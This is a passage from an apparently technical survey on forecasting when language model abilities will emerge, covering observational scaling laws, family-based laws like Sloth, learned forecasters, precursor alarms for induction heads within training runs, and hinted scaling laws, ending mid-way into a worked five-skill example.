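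## Forecasting from statistics across many models

Most proxy scores for small models work best when the small and large models share the same training data. But developers have released hundreds of models from dozens of families, and most have scores on standard tests. With an observational scaling law, a forecaster fits one formula across many existing models and uses it to predict a task score from a few general capability measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the law is called "observational" because researchers estimate these measures from observed test scores instead of training their own models.

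### From test scores to a formula

Compute is a poor scale for comparing models from different families, because some developers get much more capability from the same amount than others do. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) assumes that all families share the same few capabilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

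They first collected scores for about 100 public models, including 77 base models from 21 families. The scores came from eight standard tests covering general knowledge, common sense, school maths, programming, truthfulness and several languages.

Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that vary most between models. The first component is roughly an average of all the scores and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives most weight to maths and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together, the three account for about 97% of the variation.

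They then checked how these measures relate to compute. For model $m$ in family $f$, with training compute $C_m$, each capability measure should follow

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe the family's efficiency. For the first component, this straight line fitted well within each family ($R^2$ above 0.9).

Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve from the capability measures to the score $Y_m$ on the target task:

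$$Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

To make the results easier to read, they converted each model's capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. With $C$ in units of $10^{21}$ FLOPs, two of their fitted formulas are

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = 2.00\log_{10} C - 6.11 \quad \text{(unscrambling words)}$$

$$\ln\frac{Y}{1-Y} = 5.50\log_{10} C - 8.92 \quad \text{(three-digit subtraction)}$$

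Solving them for three levels of accuracy gives:

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 9.0 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 1.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

Subtraction goes from 10% to 90% with about a sixfold increase in compute, while unscrambling needs more than a 150-fold increase. Both curves are smooth, but subtraction would look like a sudden jump on a chart of five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute. Ruan and colleagues think such sparse data explains much of the debate about emergence.

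The formula predicts one score from other scores of the same model. For a model that nobody has trained yet, a forecaster must first predict its capability measures, which adds another source of error.

### How well did it predict stronger models?

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs) and predicted the performance of the other 30. They tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: the two in the table, plus two-digit multiplication and answering questions in Persian. On all four, predictions from the capability measures had a much lower squared error than predictions from compute.

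Many of the 47 weaker models were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues made the forecasting test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and removing the school maths test from the capability measures. The method was less accurate at predicting how well models transliterate words into the phonetic alphabet, where the real scores didn't quite follow the extrapolated curve. They suggest that the standard tests may not cover the ability this task needs.

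The method also works for models whose training compute is secret. It was tested on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, by holding out the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points higher than any model in the fit. This is impressive, but one or two models are a very small test set. When the top 20% were held out on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

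Ruan and colleagues used the same approach to predict how much a prompting method helps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Self-consistency samples several such answers (five in this case) and takes the most common one. They fitted a separate curve for each way of prompting on GSM8K, so the gap between two curves gives the benefit at each level of capability. The curves fitted to the 47 weaker models predicted the stronger models' performance well, and the benefit of chain-of-thought grew much more with capability than the benefit of self-consistency. Twelve carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, so a forecaster can apply the method to a new task without testing many models.

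The best evidence comes from predictions published in advance, which could not have been tuned to the results they predicted. The formulas were released in May 2024 and checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than most of the models in the original data. They predicted performance well on the emergent tasks and reasonably well on GSM8K, though the GSM8K formula for prompting without chain-of-thought was slightly inaccurate. The test was limited, because the new models arrived within four months and the predictions used their actual scores on the standard tests.

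A larger analysis supports only part of the scheme. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* applied the same kind of component analysis to many more models, most of which had been trained further after pretraining. Three components again explained nearly all the variation (about 95%), but only the first clearly rose with compute. A forecaster can therefore project the first component, general capability, with some confidence, but not the second and third, which Ruan and colleagues needed for their best predictions.

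### Were the models already past the threshold?

Wu and Lo (2025) object in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that studies like this one usually include models that have already passed the point of emergence. If so, the researchers are extrapolating from a rise that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting a rise while scores are still flat.

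The fitted formulas suggest that the objection is right for some tasks. At the reduced limit for arithmetic, a Llama 2 model would already get about 16% of three-digit subtractions right, and models from more efficient families would do better. At the usual limit, a Llama 2 model would unscramble about 9% of words. It would answer only about 2% of the Persian questions, so that forecast was close to a real prediction from before the jump. It was also one of the less certain forecasts, with a wide confidence interval, because few models in the fit scored above chance.

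Ruan and colleagues' earlier paper contains a partial answer. They varied the cut-off widely and in some runs set it by accuracy on the task itself, so that the fit included only models that did badly. The capability measures had a lower overall error than compute in seven of eight set-ups. This shows that they are the better predictor, but not that either predictor works when every model is at chance. Ruan and colleagues describe the models in their fits as slightly above random, and fitting an S-shaped curve requires at least a few such models.

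Wu and Lo look for information that the average score hides. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups, according to how well the models below the threshold had done on each. For every question they took $p$, the probability of the correct option as a share of the total for all the options, and calculated

$$-(1-p)^2$$

so that zero is a perfect score. Below the threshold, the groups moved in opposite directions. As models grew, the easiest questions improved and then got worse, while the hardest got worse and then improved. Past the threshold, both improved.

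Such trends can cancel when scores are averaged. Suppose four models of increasing size score 40, 50, 45 and 70% on easy questions and 20, 10, 15 and 40% on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the averages are 30, 30, 30 and 55%, so someone who saw only the averages would have no warning of the jump.

Wu and Lo attribute the results on hard questions to models first learning an easier task that resembles the real one. For example, one question asks where heat does *not* flow, and small models tended to pick an option that would be correct without the "not". A model that knows enough physics to pick that option must also learn to read more accurately before it can answer correctly. Wu and Lo compare the dip on easy questions to double descent, a pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

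Scores on the easy and hard questions followed opposing trends on six multiple-choice tasks, though some of the early divergence could come from how the questions were sorted. The easy group contains questions where the smaller models happened to favour the right answer. As those models become more confident, their scores will rise on the easy group and fall on the hard group, even if they have learned nothing useful. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would help to settle this.

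The Slice-and-Sandwich forecasting method uses three groups instead of ten. It fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the threshold, then extends both curves and averages them. A straight line, also fitted to those models, converts the average into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, but an S-shaped function of compute did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped function did fairly well but failed to capture the acceleration.

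This work does attempt the harder problem, but it doesn't test the observational method, which uses capability measures instead of compute. Wu and Lo also identified the threshold by eye, from data that included the jump. A forecaster working before the jump wouldn't know whether performance on the easy questions had stopped getting worse. The curve for those questions is a fifth-degree polynomial, which can swing sharply up or down just beyond the data, so leaving out the last few models might give a very different forecast. Wu and Lo note that the opposing trends may not appear on every emergent task, and that tasks with written answers would need a different score.

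### Forecasts for agents in January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made dated forecasts for the best available models. They compared six methods on 38 models, each time fitting to earlier releases and predicting later ones. Some methods predicted a test score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure, either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. These are the typical errors (root mean square) for the leading models, in percentage points:

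| Starting from | Directly | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The method that worked best used release date to predict a general measure of capability, then used that measure to predict benchmark scores. This may be because release date reflects better training methods as well as more compute. The ranking of methods is tentative, since there were few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months. For their forecasts of future models, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo as the general measure, which was available for almost every leading model.

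Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Results depended heavily on elicitation, the effort that goes into the prompts and software around a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with little elicitation and 87% with the best (rounded to 55% and 85% in their introduction).

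Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about the best score published by the end of that year. The high forecast was around 6 points too high. The low forecast was about 20 points too low, since the same model scored about 74% with a minimal agent on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because their data came mostly from models that didn't reason at length before answering, but only the low forecast was. Elaborate agent software had raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 points but raised Opus 4.5's by only about 7, probably because developers had begun to train models directly for this kind of work. The fitted link between chat ratings and success with a simple agent no longer held. The high forecast may have overshot because the curve assumed that a perfect score was possible. If some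 of the problems are faulty, scores will level off below that.

Their other forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of computer security tasks, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, a measure of machine learning research on which the expert baseline is 1. They expected agents to reach that baseline around December 2026, but with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

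### Predicting a larger model from a smaller relative

A developer usually wants to know how a larger version of its own model will perform. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, designed a scaling law that needs only one tested model from the family. It predicts a few hidden skills from the number of parameters $s$ and training tokens $t$. For skill $k$ in family $f$,

$$\theta_{fk} = \alpha_{fk} + \beta_{1k}\ln s + \beta_{2k}\ln t + \beta_{3k}\ln s\,\ln t$$

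Sloth then models each test score as an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills, with the score for guessing as its minimum. The $\beta$ values are the same for every family, and only the starting level $\alpha_{fk}$ differs. If one developer's small model is half a standard deviation better at reasoning than a rival's of the same size and training length, Sloth predicts the same gap between their large models.

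Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. From the target family, the fit included only the smallest model. Sloth's average errors were similar to or lower than those of alternative methods, including a version of Ruan and colleagues' method. Sloth also predicted the programming score of Llama 3 70B reasonably well without using any results from that model. For maths problems, it predicted how success rises with repeated attempts. If $p_j$ is the predicted chance of solving problem $j$ in one attempt, the expected share of problems solved within $k$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_j)^k$ across problems.

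One model is enough for a forecast only if every family improves at the same rate, and this assumption is the method's main weakness. If a developer changes its training data or methods between the small model and the large one, the large model in effect belongs to a new family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also models differences between families and adds estimates of uncertainty, which a forecaster needs when only one or two related models exist.

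### Learning the shape of the curve

All of these methods assume a particular kind of curve, usually S-shaped, yet Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast accuracy from examples of past training runs. NeuNeu has 19.5 million parameters and learned from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. Its inputs are the accuracies so far and the probability that the model being forecast gives to each of 256,000 tokens.

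Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. This was 44% lower than the 3.56 for standard logistic curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. NeuNeu also did better on tasks it had never been trained on than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 77% of the time, against 64% for the logistic curves. Its 80% intervals contained the true result 78% of the time, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

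A version of the network that used the history of accuracies but no loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement. Adding the token probabilities produced the rest.

A low average error doesn't show that NeuNeu can predict jumps. On MMLU, NeuNeu's error was 2.0 points, but always guessing the average accuracy from the training runs gave an error of 3.9, so scores in these runs can't have varied much. If accuracy on a task stayed at chance through the first fifth of a run and then jumped, the accuracy history up to that point would contain no sign of the jump. Scoring NeuNeu only on such tasks would be a more useful test. The 66 tasks also have fixed answer options, and the researchers note that tasks with written answers may behave differently.

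### What has to stay the same

A forecast from past models assumes that developers will train future models in similar ways and that the same abilities will keep rising together. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* measured how long the relationship between compute and top scores lasts. For each level of compute, the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked this limit against later releases. On four of six tests, the share of newer models above the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On difficult maths problems, newer models kept exceeding the limit.

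For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit in maths rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who had fitted scores to model size in the early data would have been badly wrong about small models' maths a few years later, but less wrong about their knowledge.

Using capability measures instead of size avoids part of this problem, because better training raises the measures too. But it doesn't help if developers improve one ability and leave the others alone. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test questions can cause similar errors by raising a model's scores on the standard tests without making it more capable. Forecasts based on release dates or on trends in time horizons assume that the pace of progress will continue.

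### Capability measures and component skills

Like component skills, capability measures can improve while the score on a harder task is still close to zero. Their weights can also suggest what a task requires. Programming had a large weight in both of Ruan and colleagues' agent formulas, and reasoning was by far the most important of Sloth's skills for predicting coding performance.

A capability measure is a pattern in how scores vary between models, not something a model does, so nobody can test it alone or write training examples for it. It also depends on the analyst's choices, such as the number of hidden skills. Polo and colleagues could label three hidden skills as reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, but with only two, instruction following was mixed in with the other skills.

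Observational laws and theories of skill composition also combine skills differently. An observational law adds the skill measures together before applying the S-shaped curve, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Suppose a task needs two skills, and the law gives equal weight to the log-odds of each, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The law then makes the same prediction for a model with both skills at 50% as for a model with one at 90% and the other at 10%. If the success rates multiply instead, the first model succeeds 25% of the time and the second only 9%. The difference is small while all the skills rise together, as they mostly have, but it becomes large when a model is good at everything except one skill the task requires.

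Multiplication also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose five skills have the same success rate $p$, and the capability measure $x$ is the log-odds of $p$. The composite success rate is then

$$P = \sigma(x)^5$$

The log-odds of $P$ rise about five times as fast as $x$ when $p$ is small, but only about as fast as $x$ when $p$ is close to 1. An observational law assumes a constant rate, so fitting it to weak models makes the curve too steep. For example, the composite succeeds 0.24% of the time when each skill succeeds 30% of the time, and 1.02% when each succeeds 40% of the time. An S-shaped curve through those two points predicts 98% success when each skill reaches 90%, but the product gives 59%.

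A forecaster can check for this by fitting the curve twice, once to the weakest models and once to somewhat stronger ones. If the second curve is clearly less steep, the task may depend on a product of skills, and the first curve will probably reach high success rates too early.

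## Forecasting when an ability will appear within one training run

During a training run, developers can look inside the model for a precursor of an ability and use it to estimate when the ability will appear. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on induction heads, which are among the simplest composite mechanisms in a language model.

### How two attention heads copy a pattern

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model that uses the earlier sentence should predict "sat" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads produce this prediction. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, so "sat" carries the mark "came after *cat*". When the text reaches the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer attends to "sat" because of that mark and raises its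 probability. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Models with one layer don't develop induction heads, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output.

Olsson and colleagues think that induction heads produce most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, though their evidence is much stronger for small models than for large ones. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The ability developed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while induction heads were forming.

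Neither head is much use without the other. Marks that no later head reads don't improve the model's predictions, and a head that searches for marks finds nothing if there are none. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use a toy model to show why this leads to a jump. Like the two-parameter network that Nam and colleagues describe, it learns slowly at first and then speeds up, but it has three parts. Reduced to single numbers, these are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and their product must reach a target $s$:

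$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (s-abc)\,bc$$

Training changes $a$ in proportion to $bc$. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, $a$ at first grows about a hundred times more slowly than if both were 1.

Singh and colleagues looked for the same effect in a two-layer transformer by supplying some parts of the mechanism, already working, from the start of training. Without this help, the drop in loss lasted about 200,000 training steps. When they supplied the first layer's work, the drop was much sharper and lasted about 75,000 steps. When the model had to learn only the final copying step, the loss fell smoothly. They conclude that three parts interact: marking the previous token, matching the mark, and copying the answer.

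In this kind of multiplication, each part's learning speed depends on the others, so a forecaster can't project the parts separately and multiply the results. In Okawa and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a model learns each skill at its own pace and only the success rates multiply.

### A forecast for each of 30 runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the formation of the previous-token head predicts when the copying ability will appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on one artificial language, varying only the random seed. The language repeated material at varying distances, so the models could not succeed by always copying from a fixed number of tokens back. Howe counted the ability as present once a model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The warning sign was a first-layer head reaching a score of 0.10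 for attending to the previous token.

Across the runs, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier (range 825 to 1,125), and the rank correlation between the two times was 0.977. Howe used half of the runs to set a 300-step interval, which contained the ability's appearance in all 15 of the others. Without the alarm, a forecaster who guessed the midpoint for every run would have been wrong by up to 875 steps.

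A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well (a correlation of 0.977), but its median lead was only 50 steps, so in effect it detected the jump as it happened. Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight, and a higher one would have given earlier alarms, though probably with a worse ranking. Still, the result shows why correlation alone is a poor measure of a forecast. Weak early signs of copying in the models' behaviour did not predict the timing of the jump (a correlation of −0.03).

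Howe then committed the rule to a public repository before training new models. Under the rule, the ability should appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It appeared within that interval in all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. These tests are more convincing than the original 30 runs because Howe couldn't adjust the rule after seeing the results.

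### False alarms

An alarm that went off in every training run would also precede every appearance of the ability, so Howe trained models that could never gain it. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, and five had only one layer. The alarm didn't go off in any of them.

But that test was too easy, because tracking the previous token in the first language was useful only if there was repetition to exploit. Howe built a second language in which the token before the current one helps predict the next, so a previous-token head is useful by itself. In this language, the alarm went off in all 10 runs in which Howe had blocked the copying ability.

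The fix was to require both the previous-token head and early behavioural signs of copying in the same test, a combination Howe had specified in advance. This test gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that did gain the ability, it predicted the exact order in which they gained it, a median of 1,900 steps ahead. The behavioural signal was useless for timing in the first experiment and unreliable alone in this one, but it showed that the model had begun to use the head for copying.

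The appropriate alarm never went off in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments. If those runs were a fair sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence). For the misleading language alone, which had 10 runs, it could be as high as 26%.

Howe's earlier experiments on grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises much later, also give reason for caution. One forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, without false alarms from models that had learned the wrong structure. When Howe changed the training method, that lead collapsed because the change disrupted the signals the forecaster relied on. Another signal seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps, but a confirmation test showed that it mostly detected which training method Howe had used.

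### A fixed proportion instead of a fixed delay

The 975-step delay between alarm and event changed with the speed of training. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, made the delay 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size, the number of examples per step, made it 2.35 times as long. The original interval would have ended more than 1,000 steps before the typical event.

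Howe noticed that the alarm nevertheless came at about the same *proportion* of the way to the event. Across 80 runs, the median was 84.3%, and half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%. This gives

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. An alarm at step 10,000 means that the ability should appear around step 11,900, and between steps 11,100 and 13,600. Howe fixed this rule too before testing it at a new learning rate, and all five events fell inside the interval.

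The proportional rule is more general but less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, typical of the original 30 runs, its interval is about 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed rule. The copying ability appeared within a range of only 1,750 steps in those runs, so the interval would barely narrow the timing for a particular seed. The proportional rule is useful mainly when the training settings have changed. Nobody knows why the proportion is about 84% or whether it would be similar for another ability. Howe suggests that the ability competes with other things the model could be learning.

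### Predicting the timing before training starts

A forecaster can also estimate when induction heads will form without looking inside the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If each training step uses $B$ sequences of $C$ tokens, the number of steps before induction heads begin to form is

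$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23%, but each step uses twice as much text, so the model needs about 55% more tokens.

They report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This is somewhat flattering, because both numbers include $B \times C$, which varied enormously between models. For the number of steps, the formula explained 77 to 93% of the variation among models left out of the fit. The table compares its predictions with the averages of three runs for each of six settings, some of which were also in the data for the fit:

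| Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Predicted steps | Observed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The predictions are all within a factor of 1.6, which is very good for a forecast made before training. But the formula doesn't account for the seed, so it would have predicted the same time for all 30 of Howe's runs. The two methods work well together because a developer could use the formula to decide when to start watching closely, then update the forecast when the alarm goes off.

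Aoyama and colleagues also found that whether induction heads form at all depends on how often a token reappears in a passage and how reliably the same token follows it again. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however common the repeats were.

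The formula may not hold for other kinds of data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a minimal artificial task, the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues, however, found that longer contexts reduce the number of steps. Longer passages of ordinary text contain more repetition to learn from, but they also make the earlier copy harder to find, and which effect is stronger depends on the task.

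### Checks on public models

Howe looked for the same sequence in Pythia and two generations of OLMo, open model families whose developers published checkpoints. In the five Pythia series that Howe tested, the previous-token score was already 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, while copying was almost absent. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion, the models could copy well. One OLMo model had the previous-token head but not the full ability at 8 billion tokens, and gained the ability by 12 billion. An OLMo-2 model had the head at 1 billion tokens and the ability by its next tested checkpoint, at 21 billion.

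*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports the same order in two Pythia models. The previous-token score rose from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000, and induction followed within the same period. The researchers couldn't tell from the weights which head would become the previous-token head, so the warning starts only once that head begins to work.

These checks support the order but not the timing rule, because if the alarm comes at 84% of the time to the event, the whole warning period fits easily between two public checkpoints. All five Pythia series gained the ability at about the same token count, as the formula from Aoyama and colleagues implies for models with the same batch size and context length. The formula puts the start of the rise at about 0.8 billion tokens, which is slightly too early.

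More seeds alone don't solve the problem. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine more runs for each of five small Pythia sizes, but these also have no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. To see induction heads form in detail, *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) had to retrain the smallest Pythia model and save it every 100 steps.

A monitor should also check every head at each checkpoint. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The first set of induction heads overlapped with the final set by only about a third, because some early heads changed function and other heads became induction heads later.

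### What a frontier forecast would need

For most abilities, nobody knows which precursor to watch. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention two other precursors: attention patterns that track grammar, which form before models improve on a grammar test, and circuits for recalling facts, which form before factual knowledge improves rapidly. But they point out that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually study a finished mechanism and then look for its parts in earlier checkpoints, which they can't do for an ability that no model has yet.

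Composition theory can suggest candidates, because the composite works only once every component skill is in place. Howe's misleading language shows the difficulty. Skills such as reading code or planning are useful for many other tasks, so models will learn them whether or not a particular combination appears. An alarm based on the components alone would go off constantly. Forecasters would also need a sign that the model has begun to combine the skills, perhaps from tests of shorter composites.

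Outsiders would need access to closely spaced checkpoints, or the developer would have to run the tests during training. Even then, the warning could be brief. In Pythia, the copying ability appeared after about 0.7% of training. In a 100-day run, that would be about 17 hours after the start, and an alarm at 84% of that time would give less than three hours' warning. If the same proportion held for an ability that appeared on day 90, the alarm would give about two weeks' warning.

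The false-alarm rate is the hardest thing to measure, because it requires runs in which the ability never forms. Howe considers a library of such runs the most practical next step for developers, who could make them by removing the training data that the ability needs. Developers have already done similar filtering at moderate scale, removing hazardous biological knowledge from the training text of 6.9-billion-parameter models described by Barez and colleagues. Howe could train 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card, but a frontier developer typically has one run of its largest model and no comparison run in which the ability was blocked.

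## Comparing the methods on the same forecast

No published study appears to have tested a forecast built from component skills against fine-tuning or observational laws on the same withheld larger models, so nobody yet knows whether composition theory makes forecasts more accurate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, listed multiplicative emergence among the possible causes of sudden gains and suggested that understanding these causes might make the gains easier to predict. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea separately.

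### The nearest comparisons

For pretraining, the closest comparison is in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, which measured how much worse its predictions became when it used only simple tasks. It compared two sets of tasks rather than two forecasting methods, and did so on training runs that had already finished.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tests products of success rates more directly, on agents. In the milestone method, evaluators split a task into stages, start the agent from a prepared state at each stage, and multiply the success rates. On many tasks, the resulting estimates were lower than the rates at which agents completed the whole task.

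*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses a published case in which Phuong and colleagues ran two Gemini models ten times at each of four stages of implementing a research paper. Every run failed, and they put the upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700. But ten failures can't rule out a 20% success rate at a single stage, since a model with that rate would fail all ten runs 11% of the time. The limit is so low mainly because it multiplies the chances of success at the four stages as if they were independent.

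The method has also had a clear success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimated a system's reliability at the Towers of Hanoi puzzle by running it on a random sample of steps, each starting from the correct position. The error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew, and the system then completed more than a million steps without a mistake. This was an unusually easy case for the product rule because the steps were all of one kind, every prompt contained the strategy, and the forecast was for the same model, not a larger one.

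A law that refers to skills won't necessarily forecast better than one that doesn't. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* predicted scores for model families left out of the fit, and its skill-based law did slightly worse than a simple formula based on compute and model family. The skills in that law are statistical, so the result isn't evidence against composition theory itself, but it shows why a fair test needs simple baselines.

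### Making the task easier instead of taking it apart

The strongest new rival method doesn't require a list of skills. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give weak models part of a worked solution and measure how accuracy rises with the amount of help. In one version, the model sees the beginning of the solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has read the solution influences the choice of each token.

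Let $C$ be the logarithm of the model's compute or size, and $H$ the amount of help. Leaving out the floor and ceiling that they also fit, accuracy is

$$\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

so more help has the same effect as more scale. They fit this to small models at every level of help, then set $H = 0$ and read off the prediction for a larger model working alone.

Most of the evidence on pretraining comes from Delphi, an open series of models that the Marin project trained with a single recipe. Hinting with a stronger model, applied to models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs, predicted the GSM8K score of a $10^{23}$-FLOP model to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. On one family of Qwen models, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% on competition maths problems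 when the true score was 12%, because two small models scoring near zero hardly constrain the curve. Across all the families and tests in the main results, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

These results are very good, but the forecasts were not blind, because Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how accuracy varied across the full model families. Their main results also leave out cases in which no model, however large, solved anything without help, so they don't show how often hinting predicts an ability that never appears. On Delphi, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 with one training run instead of three at most model sizes.

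Shorter composites help a forecaster estimate combination ability, and a hint that reveals the start of a solution is similar because it leaves fewer steps to do. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe fine-tuning as another way to add a second variable to the forecast, but they didn't report a comparison of hints with fine-tuning or component scores.

### What each method has shown

When models already score above chance, a forecaster may not need any of these methods. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a power law directly to task accuracy, using only scores at least 5 points above guessing. The fit predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below 3 points. A more flexible curve did almost as well.

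The table gives the best demonstration of each method so far. "Reach" is the distance between the data and the target.

| Method | Main inputs | Demonstrated reach | Largest models tested | Blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component skills | component scores and combination ability at several scales | none to a larger language model | 13 billion parameters, within finished runs | no |
| Trend in time horizons | agents' success on tasks of known length | nearly a year | frontier agents | no, calculated afterwards |
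| Direct extrapolation | task scores clearly above chance | 6.7× compute | about 4 × 10^22 FLOPs | no |
| Fine-tuned small models | checkpoints and a few hundred or more task examples | 1.9× to 4.3× compute | 13 billion parameters | no |
| Proxy scores | expert solutions | 18× training steps | 7 billion parameters | no |
| Hinting | worked solutions | 1,000× compute | 32 billion parameters (25 billion at this reach) | no |
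| Observational laws | many models' scores on standard tests | four months of new releases | 405 billion parameters | partly, as it used the new models' standard test scores |
| Release date and chat ratings | dates and ratings of leading models | about ten months | frontier agents | yes |
| Precursor inside a run | internal measurements at closely spaced checkpoints | about 15% of the run | two-layer models | yes |

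The method that forecasts furthest ahead isn't necessarily the best. The 18-fold forecast from proxy scores was for fairly easy multiple-choice tests, while the much shorter forecasts from fine-tuning started with models that scored at chance. Forecasting from component skills has the weakest record in the table, mainly because nobody has tried it on this problem.

### An example with five skills

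Suppose a task needs five independent, equally hard skills. One model succeeds at each skill 50% of the time, and another with ten times the compute succeeds 65% of the time. How well will a model do on the whole task after two more tenfold increases in compute?

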